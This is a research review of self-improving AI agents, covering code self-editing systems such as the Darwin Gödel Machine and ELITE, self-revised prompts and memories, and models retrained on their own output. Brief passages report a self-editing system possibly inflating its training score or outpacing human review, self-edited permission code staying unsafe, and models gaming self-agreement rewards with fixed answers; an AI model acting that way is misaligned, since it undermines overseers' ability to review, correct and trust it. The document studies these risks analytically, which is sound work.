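In Rong He's reanalysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine, edits fixed the failure that prompted them no more often than chance. This may be because a single failed task gives little evidence about what is wrong with the agent in general. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) kept HGM's search but gave the editor more to compare. Some edits still start from one failure, while others use the same agent's records on two tasks or two agents' records on the same task.

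For example, an agent might run out of time on two unrelated tasks because it reruns the entire test suite after every change. Either record alone could suggest that the task was too hard, but the two together suggest that the reruns are the problem. If another agent solved one of the tasks by running only the relevant tests, its record also shows a possible fix.

Liu and colleagues use a simple model to show why this should help. Each task depends on several parts of the agent, and the editor picks one part to change from a list of suspects:

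chance of a repair = share of suspects that are faulty × chance of fixing a faulty part

If a failed task depends on ten parts, two of them faulty, an editor choosing at random picks a faulty part 20% of the time. If a second failed task shares only four of those parts, including both faulty ones, choosing among the shared parts raises the chance to 50%. This assumes that both tasks fail for the same reason. If they don't, the parts they share may all be fine, and the comparison misleads the editor. Liu and colleagues also simulated whole searches, but they set the size of the advantage themselves. When they set it to zero, the new system did about as well as HGM.

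In the real experiments, HGM and the Mendel Gödel Machine both made 24 edits and ran 200 tests. On about 60 Polyglot tasks, the starting agent scored 50.8%, HGM 77.9% and the Mendel Gödel Machine 93.2%. The Mendel Gödel Machine's lead was smaller on SWE-bench, where it scored 78.3% and HGM scored 73.3%, a difference of three tasks.

Liu and colleagues then removed each kind of comparison in turn. Without comparisons between tasks, the Polyglot score fell to 79.7%, and without comparisons between agents, it fell to 74.6%. They conclude that both kinds contribute. But HGM uses neither and scored 77.9%, so adding one kind changed the result by only one or two tasks. The large gain appeared only when the system used both. The two might reinforce each other, but the full system could also have had a lucky run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran few repetitions because of the cost.

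They also acknowledge that failed edits can still waste the budget. Their comparisons measure final scores, so the gain could come from fewer harmful edits, more useful ones, or both.

### Letting the system edit its editing procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the instructions for diagnosing failures and proposing improvements are fixed. *Hyperagents* puts the code that solves tasks and the code that writes edits into one program, which can rewrite both. The program starts with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the codebase. It cannot change the language model, the tasks, the scoring or the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

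As in STOP, one bad edit can therefore make later edits worse, though the archive limits the damage. Keeping the final test tasks hidden stops the system from training on them, but the system could still inflate its training score. A system that improves its own editing might also change faster than people can review it. The experiments ran in isolated containers without general internet access.

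The researchers ran each method five times. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. After 100 rounds, the full method's median accuracy on held-out papers was 71%, with a 95% interval of 59% to 75%. When the original editor made all the edits, the median was 0%, with an interval of 0% to 13%. Without an archive, the median was also 0%, but the interval was 0% to 56%.

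The starting agent gave its answers in a format that the scoring program couldn't read, so a score of 0% on a yes-or-no question reflects a formatting failure rather than poor judgement. Much of the difference between methods may therefore come from whether the editor fixed the format. A second task, designing reward functions that train a simulated robot, had no such all-or-nothing step. On that task, the full system scored 0.372 and the fixed editor scored 0.213.

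The researchers also tested the editing code separately. They froze editing code that had evolved on these two tasks and gave it 50 rounds to produce an agent that grades olympiad maths solutions. Starting from an agent that scored zero, it achieved a median gain of 62 points, compared with zero for the original editing code. Transferring only the evolved task-solving code gave 10 points. This is good evidence that self-editing had produced a better editor, although the maths agent also had to start by fixing its output format. The benefit may be mostly a head start, since after 200 rounds of full self-editing, agents that started with evolved code scored 64% and those that started from scratch scored 61%.

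The extra freedom brought no clear advantage on coding itself. The best agents solved a median of 26.7% of the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with 30.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, though they also started from a lower score.

Some of the evolved editors had built their own defences against silent regressions, such as recording scores across versions and keeping notes on which changes had helped. In one run, a change to the paper-review instructions led the agent to accept 94% of papers, and accuracy fell from 61% to 52%. The system recorded the change in its notes as an over-correction, and the next edit added stricter grounds for rejection.

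### Accepting edits without a benchmark score

Benchmark tests take up most of the budget in these systems. Ren and colleagues removed them from the loop altogether. Their system, ELITE, works in rounds:

1. The agent reads its own code and proposes seven improvements.
2. It makes each improvement on a separate copy of itself.
3. An ordinary program checks that each copy compiles, loads its tools and changes only permitted files.
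4. The agent compares the copies that pass, decides which changes fit together and writes them into one new version.
5. A stricter check runs the new version through a few short scenarios. If it fails, the old version stays.

Comparing code can catch faults that would not make an agent crash. In one run, a trial copy's editing tool accepted approximate matches. When told to replace "timeout_s", which wasn't in the file, it overwrote "timeout_ms" instead. The merged version kept the useful part of the change, ignoring trailing spaces, but rejected the false match.

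Ren and colleagues counted the failures in one ten-round run. Of 48 trial copies, 41 passed the first check, and six of the seven rejections were false alarms. Seven rounds produced a merged version, and five of those versions passed the second check. In the other three rounds, the system failed before it had anything to merge, so half of the rounds produced an update. The 85% pass rate for trial copies isn't comparable with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 49% viability rate, because that system used an older model and its agents had to complete coding tasks to count as working.

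The first four merged versions passed, and two of the last three were rejected. One would expect this if editing gets harder as the agent grows, but chance alone would put both rejections in the last three merges about one time in seven.

The checks miss most silent regressions. Two of the five accepted updates lowered the score on SWE-bench Pro, though later updates more than made up for the drops. The first update raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the other four together added only 5 points. So ELITE may be good mainly at fixing obvious flaws in a simple starting agent, although it also improved an established agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 from 71.7% to 83.3%.

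The scores below are averages of three runs with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, except those of the starting agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine and HGM used the SWE-bench Pro tasks to choose among agents. None of the systems used the other two benchmarks during self-improvement.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
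| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE without checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

The two systems that selected by score gained over 26 points on the tasks used for selection and almost nothing elsewhere. Some of their edits probably helped only on those tasks, and some of the gain may come from selecting versions that scored well by chance. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues moved an HGM agent from Polyglot to SWE-bench Pro, it scored 13.3%, slightly below the starting agent's 16.7%. Repeated testing on the same tasks can therefore hide regressions on other work.

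ELITE cost about $8 per run, compared with $30 for HGM and $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The checks rejected few versions, but without them ELITE ended up well below where it started. ELITE has no archive and no scores, so if it accepts a faulty version, every later version builds on it. If two in seven merged versions are faulty, as in the run that Ren and colleagues counted, only about one run in ten would make seven merges without accepting a fault.

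### Fewer broken edits or only better scores

The comparison with and without checks is the clearest measurement of breakage among these systems. Unscreened faults can turn a 13-point average gain into an 11-point loss. Quick automatic checks can prevent this by stopping faulty versions from spreading, but they don't make the editor less likely to write them.

The test of transferred editing code in *Hyperagents* comes closest to showing that self-editing makes the edits themselves better. However, it measures the score of the best agent after 50 rounds, which could rise because fewer edits fail or because the successful ones help more. HGM and the Mendel Gödel Machine achieve better final scores for the same number of tests, and HGM also saves computing time, but neither result establishes that fewer edits broke something. SICA recovered from harmful edits, but its scores give no sign that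 they became rarer, since its largest drop came at the thirteenth of 15 edits.

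## Agents that rewrite their own instructions and memory

An agent that rewrites its instructions or memory rarely crashes, because a language model accepts almost any text and still produces an answer. In controlled experiments by Rong He, two small models made 972 revisions of their own instructions, and 98% of these left a working agent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, only 49% of code edits left a working agent, though the test was stricter. The few failures among text edits also depend partly on how strictly the surrounding program reads them. In a pilot, 86 of 120 revisions by one model counted as working, and the number rose to 117 after Rong He made the program more tolerant.

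Text edits therefore fail mostly by silently breaking tasks the agent could already do. *The Regression Tax* (2026) examined how agents are affected by skills, which are written instructions for particular kinds of task. The skills turned 553 failures into successes and 324 successes into failures, so the losses cancelled 59% of the gains. A skill can change an agent's behaviour even if the agent never opens it, because the model always reads its name and description.

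### Revising instructions after one failure

In the first of He's two studies, the model Qwen3-4B answered 180 reasoning questions and got 79.4% right. It was following three lines of instructions, one of which required it to keep its reasoning under 150 words and finish with a line beginning "Answer:". He then showed it one of its 37 failures, chosen at random, along with the correct answer, and asked it to diagnose the mistake and rewrite the instructions. Every revision started from the original instructions.

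Of the 27 working revisions, 14 (52%) repaired the failure shown in the feedback, while revisions repaired 27% of the other failures, so the feedback clearly influenced the edits. But the overall score fell by 19 points on average, and only four revisions scored higher than the original. A typical revision repaired about 10 failures and broke about 44 correct answers.

More than half of the newly wrong answers failed because of length or format. The model reached its output limit before giving an answer in 30% of cases, used the wrong format in 16%, and left out the answer line in 12%. Many revisions had dropped or reworded the instruction about length and format. Scores fell by an average of 4.9 points with the nine revisions that kept it and 26 points with the other 18. The experiment didn't control which revisions kept the instruction, so other differences between them may explain part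 of this gap. With a higher output limit and more lenient marking, the average loss was still 9.8 points.

Misleading feedback doesn't seem to have been the main cause. Three revisions written without seeing any failure lost 35 points on average, though three is a very small sample.

Revision worked better when the instructions contained a real mistake. Adding wrong rules, including one to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten and one to write counts in words when the expected answer was a numeral, cut the score to 53.3%. Revisions then gained 5.4 points on average, and 21 of 28 beat the version they started from. Most changed the suspected rule and left the format line alone, and correcting one bad rule could fix many failures.

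The model was still poor at recognising some of the bad rules. Five of the six revisions that followed a rounding failure limited the rounding rule, but none of the 12 that followed a number-words failure fixed the number-words rule. In six of those 12 cases, the model attributed its wrong answer to disobeying the rule, when obeying it had caused the error.

These results suggest that revising instructions becomes riskier as they improve, because there are fewer shared mistakes to fix and more correct answers to break.

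### Keeping part of the text out of reach

In the second study, the program around the model added the rules on length and format after the editable instructions, so no revision could remove them. When the instructions had no planted mistake, Qwen3-4B's revisions lowered the score on 240 held-out questions by only 0.2 to 1.0 points on average. Across instructions with and without planted mistakes, revisions turned 5% to 7% of correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 31% for sound instructions and 11% for instructions with planted mistakes in the first study.

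This supports the idea that losing the format line caused much of the damage, but he also used different questions, ran the model at higher numerical precision, and divided the instructions into seven sections. Any of these changes could have reduced the losses. A cleaner test would run the experiment twice and change only whether the editor could alter the format line.

Even with the format protected, revisions by a second model, Phi-4-mini, broke 13% to 17% of correct answers. They also fixed enough failures that the average score stayed about the same or rose slightly.

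Limiting each revision to one section also had mixed effects, reducing breakage by 0.6 points for Qwen3-4B but raising it by 2.4 points for Phi-4-mini. He also tested an agent that answered questions about a shop database using helper functions it could edit. Full rewrites broke only 0.3% of its correct answers, mainly because more than half of the rewrites changed nothing. Edits limited to one part broke about 5% but raised accuracy by 11.2 points, compared with 4.4 points for full rewrites. He used knowledge of the bugs to choose which part could be edited, so the gain would probably be smaller without that knowledge.

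Other systems restrict edits in similar ways. In *SkillEvoReg* (2026), the editor can read a whole skill but can change only marked passages. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) reports that none of 27 accepted edits to specialised skills made the agent consistently fail a task it had solved before, though eight led to an occasional failure. Those edits had passed acceptance checks, so the result doesn't show that narrow edits are safe without testing.

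### Repeated revision of the same prompt

A prompt that gets worse after one revision may recover after the next, or its performance may swing back and forth. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) studied a system at Massachusetts General Hospital that repeatedly revised a prompt for finding symptoms in clinical notes. The system broadened the criteria when the prompt missed too many cases and tightened them when the prompt raised too many false alarms.

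For brain fog, which appeared in 3% of notes, the system's sensitivity (the share of real cases it found) swung between 1.0 and 0.0 over seven iterations. When it found none, it was still 95% accurate, because nearly all the notes were negative. Labelling every note negative would have been about 97% accurate.

The swings involved only a few notes. About six of the 200 validation notes mentioned brain fog, so each one changed sensitivity by about 17 points. But performance also fell for the two more common symptoms. The F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.72 to 0.60 for chest pain and from 0.75 to 0.41 for shortness of breath.

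Cagan and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, an agent redirected the revisions whenever progress stalled. This raised the F1 score for brain fog to 0.47 on the development notes, but the same prompt scored zero on the validation notes. The second was to choose the best of the seven prompts afterwards, using the development notes. This avoided the collapse, but it selected the first prompt for all three symptoms, so the six later iterations contributed nothing to the final result.

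Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) concludes that it is better to let an agent keep revising its prompt and then pick the best version than to steer the revisions. The study's three symptoms and one model are thin evidence for a general rule, and picking the best version requires a good test. For brain fog, the selected prompt scored 0.25 on the validation notes, while the second prompt would have scored 0.44.

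A mistaken diagnosis can also make each edit worse than the last. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Luna added code to its scaffold that shortened its work history. This deleted information the model needed, so its runs got longer. Luna attributed the longer runs to useless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over three iterations. Its average score ended 9.23 points below its starting point.

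In the same experiments, the stronger model in each family gained more from editing its scaffold. Each model both wrote and used its own edits, so the stronger models may have used their edits better rather than written better ones. Lin and colleagues tested the two roles separately and found only small differences between editors, and the best editor varied by benchmark.

Repeated revision can also be stable. In one experiment, loops of eight revisions kept a new version only if it did at least as well as the old one on 180 separate questions. When the starting instructions were sound, held-out accuracy changed by less than a percentage point on average. When they contained a deliberately planted rounding mistake, it rose by 13 to 15 points. The loops did not make the instructions progressively worse, but they found no improvements beyond fixing the obvious mistake.

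### Memories that spread mistakes

Many agents write notes after each task and consult them in later ones. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two such memory systems on web-browsing tasks, mainly with GPT-5-mini. They ran each experiment three times and also shuffled the order of the tasks.

In 17 of 24 comparisons, results varied more from run to run when the agent had memory than when it didn't. On one group of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with the newer system, ReasoningBank. An early success or failure affects which notes the agent writes, and those notes affect what it does next.

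Task order mattered more. On the WebArena benchmark, ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 1.5 points with tasks in the usual order, a gain small enough to be chance, but lowered it by 4.5 points when the tasks were shuffled. The usual order starts with easier tasks, which presumably makes the agent's early notes more reliable.

Some of the agent's notes recommended programming interfaces that it couldn't use, because it could only control a browser. In another case, a map website was slow to load, so the agent estimated a travel distance with a formula for the shortest path over a sphere. This sometimes gave an acceptable answer, and the agent saved the method as a lesson. The earlier that note entered its memory, the more often the agent used it in later tasks.

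Ye and colleagues then gave the model that writes the notes the scoring criteria, reports of failed clicks and a clearer description of what the agent could do. This removed 31% of the loss under shuffled orders, but the agent still did worse than with no memory. Neither memory system tests whether a note helps before storing it, so these results show what happens without screening.

### Why evolving memory systems level off

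Some systems also revise the prompts and code that store and retrieve memories. Fang, Wang and colleagues studied why such systems tend to improve quickly and then stall (*Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*, 2026). They tracked which questions the system began to answer correctly after each revision and which it began to get wrong. They also retested unchanged systems to measure how many answers changed by chance.

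Leaving chance aside, a revision's effect is:

change in score = failures repaired − correct answers broken

Suppose a system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and 20 of its 40 failures have the same cause. An edit that repairs 40% of those 20 and breaks 5% of the correct answers repairs 8 and breaks 3, a gain of 5. Once the system answers 80 correctly and only five failures still have that cause, an edit with the same rates repairs 2 and breaks 4, a loss of 2.

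Fang and colleagues found a similar pattern. In EvolveMem, one of the systems, the share of questions that each revision repaired beyond chance fell from 4.0% in the first half of a run to 1.9% in the second, while the share it broke rose from 1.3% to 2.3%. Across six methods and three benchmarks, later revisions broke at least as many questions as they repaired in 16 of the 18 combinations, including changes due to chance. The systems reject revisions that lower the measured score, so performance usually plateaus rather than declines.

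Better diagnosis led to edits that fixed more wrong answers, but it didn't reduce how many correct answers the edits broke. In two of the systems, 17 of 28 edits aimed at the main source of failures raised the score by more than chance would explain, compared with one of 42 other edits. Both kinds broke about 4% to 6% of correct answers, probably because all questions use the same retrieval settings and prompts, so an edit meant for one group of questions changes what the model reads for the others.

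Chance also made progress look larger than it was. Depending on the system, 50% to 96% of accepted revisions changed the score by no more than retesting an unchanged system might. In a system called MemPro, only four of 98 repairs recorded late in its runs held up when the researchers tested the old and new versions three times each.

### Tests for silent regressions

Screening helped in some of He's experiments but not in others. The editor had up to three attempts, and the screen accepted the first revision that did no worse than the original on a separate set of questions. For Phi-4-mini, screening cut the share of correct answers that full rewrites broke from 14.0% to 9.6% and raised the average gain from 2.4 to 3.7 points. For Qwen3-4B, it raised the full-rewrite gain from 1.2 to 1.9 points but made no difference when the model first chose which section to edit. When the original instructions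 were already sound, every method left Qwen3-4B slightly worse on average, with or without screening.

An average score can hide regressions, because a revision that fixes ten questions and breaks nine still raises it. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) counts repaired and broken questions separately and accepts an edit only if the repairs outnumber the breakages by more than chance would explain. In its simplest form, the rule treats each changed question as a coin toss. Five repairs and three breakages are weak evidence, since eight tosses give at least five heads 36% of the time. Eight repairs and no breakages would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time.

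The stricter rule was tested with four models on five benchmarks. When edits were accepted for any rise in the average score, they broke 2.4% to 45.6% of the questions the agent could already solve. The stricter rule cut this to zero in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and raised the final score in all 20, by 8.7 points on average. In the earlier comparison of acceptance rules that included TRUST, the strictest rules left most agents without any improvement. The results may differ because edits broke more on some of these five benchmarks. The stricter rule helped most where regressions were common.

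Another approach is to keep a set of tests with each skill. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) generated tests from a skill's past successes and failures, then used them to accept, repair or reject later edits. For example, an edit to a search skill might improve how it ranks documents but drop an earlier step that removes duplicates. The final answer may still be right on most searches, so the tests also check that the step took place.

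Across 12 combinations of method and benchmark, ordinary skill editing reduced accuracy on old tasks by an average of 13.9 points. With the tests, the loss fell to 5.0 points, and accuracy on new tasks was one point lower than without them. The tests increased computation by about 14% in the standard setup. Of the edits accepted after repair, 9% caused regressions when the tests stayed fixed, compared with 24% when the system generated tests from the edit itself.

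Accuracy on an old task still fell after 18% of accepted updates if no test covered the task, compared with 4% if one did. The tests also caught fewer faults when an update changed five skills at once.

Better screening of edits doesn't always produce a clearly better system. Fang and colleagues gave MemPro repeated testing, a chance to repair harmful edits and a stricter acceptance rule. Repairing the edits cut the number of lasting regressions per revision from 2.5 to 1.4. In five runs of each version, the modified system gained 4.8 points on held-out questions and the original gained 3.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

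### When faults survive later edits

A fault can also persist after it is discovered if the system keeps using the faulty version. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied this with code that checks whether an agent has permission to act. Language models edited the code to make it more efficient, for example by saving the result of a permission check to reuse later. The researchers then changed how permissions worked, so that a saved result could be out of date.

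In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept selecting an unsafe program even though its archive contained a correct one. The archive still ranked programs by scores from before the change. Updating the scores removed every failure on the main tests, but three of the 48 selected programs were still unsafe on new combinations of events. Old instructions and memories can presumably become outdated in the same way, so restoring an earlier version that scored well may not be safe.

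Faults also persisted when a system rejected every proposed repair and left the faulty program running. In another test, three models tried to repair 42 faulty programs over six generations. When they edited the faulty version, 14 programs were still unsafe at the end, compared with one when they started from the original correct version. Most of this difference came from Qwen3 Coder, while Devstral 2 repaired all its programs either way.

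A safer rule was to return to an earlier version only if it passed the current tests, and to pause if none did. In a separate study of 288 groups of runs, the final programs this rule selected were all fully correct. They still saved an average of more than 43% in running costs, not counting the cost of the tests.

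## Models that retrain on their own output

A language model can also change itself through training. In the usual loop, the model writes answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The retrained model then writes the next batch. For example, a model that solves a problem in three of ten attempts trains on the three correct answers and may then solve it in five of ten. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a fully automated version, in which the model also gathers its own data.

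Damage from a weight edit is hard to find because the model keeps producing answers and because the damage can appear in abilities the edit wasn't meant to change. Comparing two versions of a program shows which lines changed, but a training update changes numbers that many abilities share, so practice on Python problems can alter how the model writes C++ or answers history questions. Developers can restore earlier weights only if they saved them and notice the harm. Saving every version takes a lot of storage. One copy of the 7-billion-parameter model in the first experiment below takes about 46 gigabytes, so keeping every version from a 200-step run would take about 9 terabytes.

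Writers often use "collapse" for several different failures. A model can lose variety and keep producing the same few kinds of answer. It can forget how to do something when it trains on new material. It can also become more confident in wrong answers if the evaluator shares its errors, because training then rewards those answers.

Testing old skills can reveal forgetting, but a model can lose variety while its score stays the same. Suppose a varied model solves every problem in half of its attempts, while a rigid model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50% on a single attempt. With ten attempts per problem, the varied model solves 99.9% and the rigid one still solves 50%. The rigid model has also stopped learning, because the loop trains on successful attempts and the model produces none for the problems it can't solve.

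### Rise and collapse during training

In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Jianzhe Lin (2026) trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5 on competitive programming problems. The model wrote 16 programs per problem, and a grader ran the problem's tests on each program and gave it a reward of 1 if it passed them all and 0 otherwise. Lin trained the models with REINFORCE, a simple form of reinforcement learning that makes rewarded outputs more likely.

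In one run, the larger model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell to almost zero by step 200. The kind of problem and the grader stayed the same throughout. Lin thinks training first strengthened useful habits, then reduced the model's variety to a few brittle patterns. The experiments tracked only the success rate, so this explanation is untested. A common safeguard, penalising the model for drifting from an earlier version, did not prevent the falls.

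The size of the rise and fall is uncertain because each step's score came from 16 attempts at one randomly chosen problem. The same weights can score 100% on an easy problem and 0% on a hard one. Lin restarted training from the versions saved at steps 50 and 150. After 20 more steps, the run from step 50 scored 81% and the run from step 150 scored 0%, which Lin takes as evidence that the starting version matters a great deal. But averaged over all 20 steps, the two runs scored 27% and 24%.

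Repeated runs give better evidence. Lin trained models in ten "campaigns" of 20 steps each, with each campaign continuing from the one before. Five runs with the larger model ended at an average of 11.8%, less than half the 25.0% it scored before this training. But on a separate set of Python problems, 7-billion-parameter models that had gone through five campaigns averaged 41.5%, while a 32-billion-parameter model without this training scored 34.2%. A badly damaged model should not beat one more than four times its size, so the measured extent of the collapse depends heavily on the test.

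Lin also warns that a loop that tracks only one score can make a model worse at other skills without anyone noticing. The evidence is thin. After three campaigns, models with plain training scored 45.6% on Python, the tracked skill, and 17.8% on C++, which was not tracked. Models trained with an early version of an acceptance gate scored 32.1% and 24.3%. With three models in each group, the C++ difference could be chance. There is also no C++ score for the untrained model, so it is unclear whether plain training damaged that skill or merely failed to improve it. A third test, with prompts in languages other than English, could not detect any loss because every model scored about zero.

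### What an acceptance gate can save

After each campaign, Lin's gate, CARE, starts the next one from the saved version with the highest score. If the score had fallen far below its peak, CARE also shortens the next campaign. Lin compared this with early stopping, which ends each campaign about three steps after the point where the previous one peaked. A third option was to replace REINFORCE with GRPO, which scores each program relative to the others written for the same problem. The table gives average success rates after ten campaigns.

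| Training method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| REINFORCE with gate | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2% | 22.2% |
| GRPO | 6.8% | 20.7% |
| GRPO with gate | 4.7% | 20.4% |
| GRPO with early stopping | not tested | 17.0% |

With REINFORCE, the gate nearly doubled the smaller model's final score and helped in four of five paired runs. The 95% interval for the gain was wide, from 0.4 to 8.9 points. The larger model's 2-point gain could easily be due to chance.

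According to Lin, the gate acts too late. The larger model's score typically fell around step 17 of 20, and about 78% of the fall came in a single step. The gate can restore the peak version afterwards, but the score then falls again in the next campaign. Scores based on one problem per step would also drop suddenly by chance, and would sometimes make an ordinary version look like a peak.

Early stopping did better with the larger model and took about 55% as much computing time as plain training. GRPO also ended higher, although the average fall from peak to end barely changed, at 16.5 points compared with 17.6. Even combining the two was unreliable. One of the three combined runs reached 64.8% in the seventh campaign but ended the tenth at zero.

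No method brought the larger model back to the 25.0% it scored before training. By this measure, the safeguards reduced the damage but did not produce lasting improvement.

### How rare cases disappear

Random sampling alone can make a model lose variety, even if nobody rewards it for narrowing. Suppose a model writes 100 sentences, each about one animal. It picks a dog 90% of the time and each of ten rarer animals 1% of the time. The next model learns the exact frequencies in those sentences and writes 100 of its own.

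Each rare animal has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first 100 sentences (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so no later model can produce it. On average, about 6.3 of the ten rare animals remain after the first round, 4.7 after the second, 2.7 after the fifth and 1.6 after the tenth. A test that covered only the most common animal would show no change.

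The average share of each animal stays at 1%, because the survivors become more common as others vanish. This fits the point in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) that training a model on exact samples of its own output changes nothing on average. Random variation causes the harm in the example, because an animal whose share happens to fall to zero cannot recover, though one with a low share can.

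This effect is called model collapse. As *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts, Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that indiscriminate training on model-written content causes "irreversible defects": rare events vanish and the model's behaviour narrows. Performance on rare cases suffers early. In the extreme case that *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes, a language model trained only on its own output eventually produces a single outcome.

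In later work from 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported that models can avoid collapse if generated data are added to the real data instead of replacing them, according to *Technohybridism* (2026). In the animal example, each model would then train on all the sentences so far, including the original human-written ones, so any animal in the original text would stay in the training data.

Fresh real data can also restore what an earlier round lost. If 50 of the 100 sentences in each round come from real text, a vanished animal has about a 40% chance of returning in the next round. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, generated data is safe only below a certain share of the training data, which varies by task. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites several studies in which accumulating real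 and generated data prevented complete collapse.

Filtering helps only if the filter checks for what is disappearing. A grammar check would accept all the sentences about dogs but would not bring back sentences about the other animals. Similarly, testing whether programs are correct removes wrong solutions but does not stop a model from losing all but one of the right ones.

### Forgetting under self-edited training

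In some loops, the model also writes its own training data. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model reads a short passage, lists what follows from it and trains on the list. If a passage gives a bridge's opening date and says that construction took eight years, the model might list the year construction began. After training, the model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. SEAL reinforces the kinds of lists that lead to better answers.

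The model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Adding its own lists to the training data raised this to 39.7%, or 47.0% after two rounds of practice in writing them. Using lists written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%.

In a second experiment, a small model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles. Zweiger and colleagues tested five of the model's edits on each of eight puzzles and counted an edit as successful if the retrained model solved the puzzle. Practice raised the number of successes from 8 of 40 to 29 of 40. The researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right training, so the rate would probably be lower on ordinary ones. Still, the result is direct evidence that a model can learn to make better edits to its own weights.

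These tests applied each edit separately. When Zweiger and colleagues applied edits one after another, performance on earlier passages gradually declined, though it did not collapse completely. When the model trained on 200 passages at once, it answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, 3.2 points less than when it learned one passage at a time, probably because the updates interfered with one another.

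*STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) adds an acceptance gate to SEAL. After each edit, the system retests the model on questions from earlier passages. If accuracy has dropped by more than 7%, the gate scales the edit down to the largest fraction that keeps the drop within that limit, and rejects the edit if even a small fraction lowers accuracy too much. Code edits have no real equivalent of this scaling, because applying half of a bug fix rarely gives half the benefit.

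Hoy and Celik compared this gate with one that limits loss of confidence and one that limits the change in the model's output probabilities. In 12 runs of eight edits, the accuracy gate produced the largest total gain, 0.397 on their accuracy scale, even though all three let the model change by a similar amount. A gate therefore works better if it measures the ability it is meant to protect. These figures come from the better of two evaluations for each gate, and comparing the gates doesn't show how much more an ungated model would have forgotten.

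A fixed percentage limit on losses also becomes more lenient as the model learns more passages. If each passage has five questions, about the average in SEAL, one newly wrong answer is a 20% loss when there is one earlier passage, but about 3% when there are seven. Small losses can also add up if a gate compares each version only with the one before, so eight edits that each lose 7 points can together lose 56. Comparing every version with a fixed baseline avoids this.

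Neelan and Seshaditya (2026), in *AutoFOAM*, use such a baseline for an agent that sets up fluid simulations. They also mix a 30% sample of the original training data into every retraining batch. They put new weights into use only after testing them on separate tasks and comparing the files that the old and new models write, line by line. The resulting agent completed all 110 test simulations without a fatal error, though that doesn't show which safeguard mattered.

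Answers that pass such a gate can still be wrong. The agent's score mainly rewards simulations that settle to a stable solution and conserve mass, and Neelan and Seshaditya point out that such a simulation can still give the wrong drag on a wing.

### Evaluators that share the model's errors

Many problems can't be graded by running a test, so some training loops have the model judge its own answers. A loop might, for instance, treat the model's most common answer as correct. If the model gives the same wrong answer in seven of ten attempts, training rewards that answer. It may then appear in nine of ten attempts, which raises the measured agreement even though the model is wrong more often.

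Chen and colleagues cite work by Tan and colleagues, who found that rewards tied to a model's confidence favour its confident mistakes. Lin cites an extreme case, reported by Kumar and colleagues in 2025, in which models trained for a long time on agreement between their own answers learned to ignore the question and give a fixed response, which agrees with itself perfectly.

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) compares self-review with other filters. Four code models went through five rounds of training on programs they had written. Each round used 5,000 programs that had passed one kind of review. One outside filter checked whether a program compiled, and another checked whether it was long enough and not too repetitive. In self-review, the model kept the quarter of its programs that it rated best. The table shows scores on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems,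 for the better of two outside filters and the better of two forms of self-review.

| Model | Before training | No review | Outside filter | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model ended well below where it started. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs verification from outside the model, but self-review gave the best final score for three of the four models. On a second benchmark, two of the models did best with no review. The stronger evidence against self-review is that by the fifth round, 32.0% of the programs that Qwen2.5-Coder accepted from itself would run, slightly fewer than the 33.4% with no review and compared with 89.8% with the compilation check. Self-review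 probably helped in the early rounds and then stopped filtering out broken programs.

Song and colleagues prove that a reviewer becomes useless once it accepts all of the model's likely outputs at the same rate. Suppose 40% of a model's programs are correct. If the reviewer accepts 90% of the correct programs and 30% of the wrong ones, two-thirds of the accepted programs are correct. If it accepts 90% of both, only 40% are correct, the same as with no review. The record still looks better, because the overall acceptance rate has risen from 54% to 90%.

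None of these filters tested whether a program solved its problem. The experiment therefore shows that self-training fails without a check for correctness, but provides little evidence about loops that have one.

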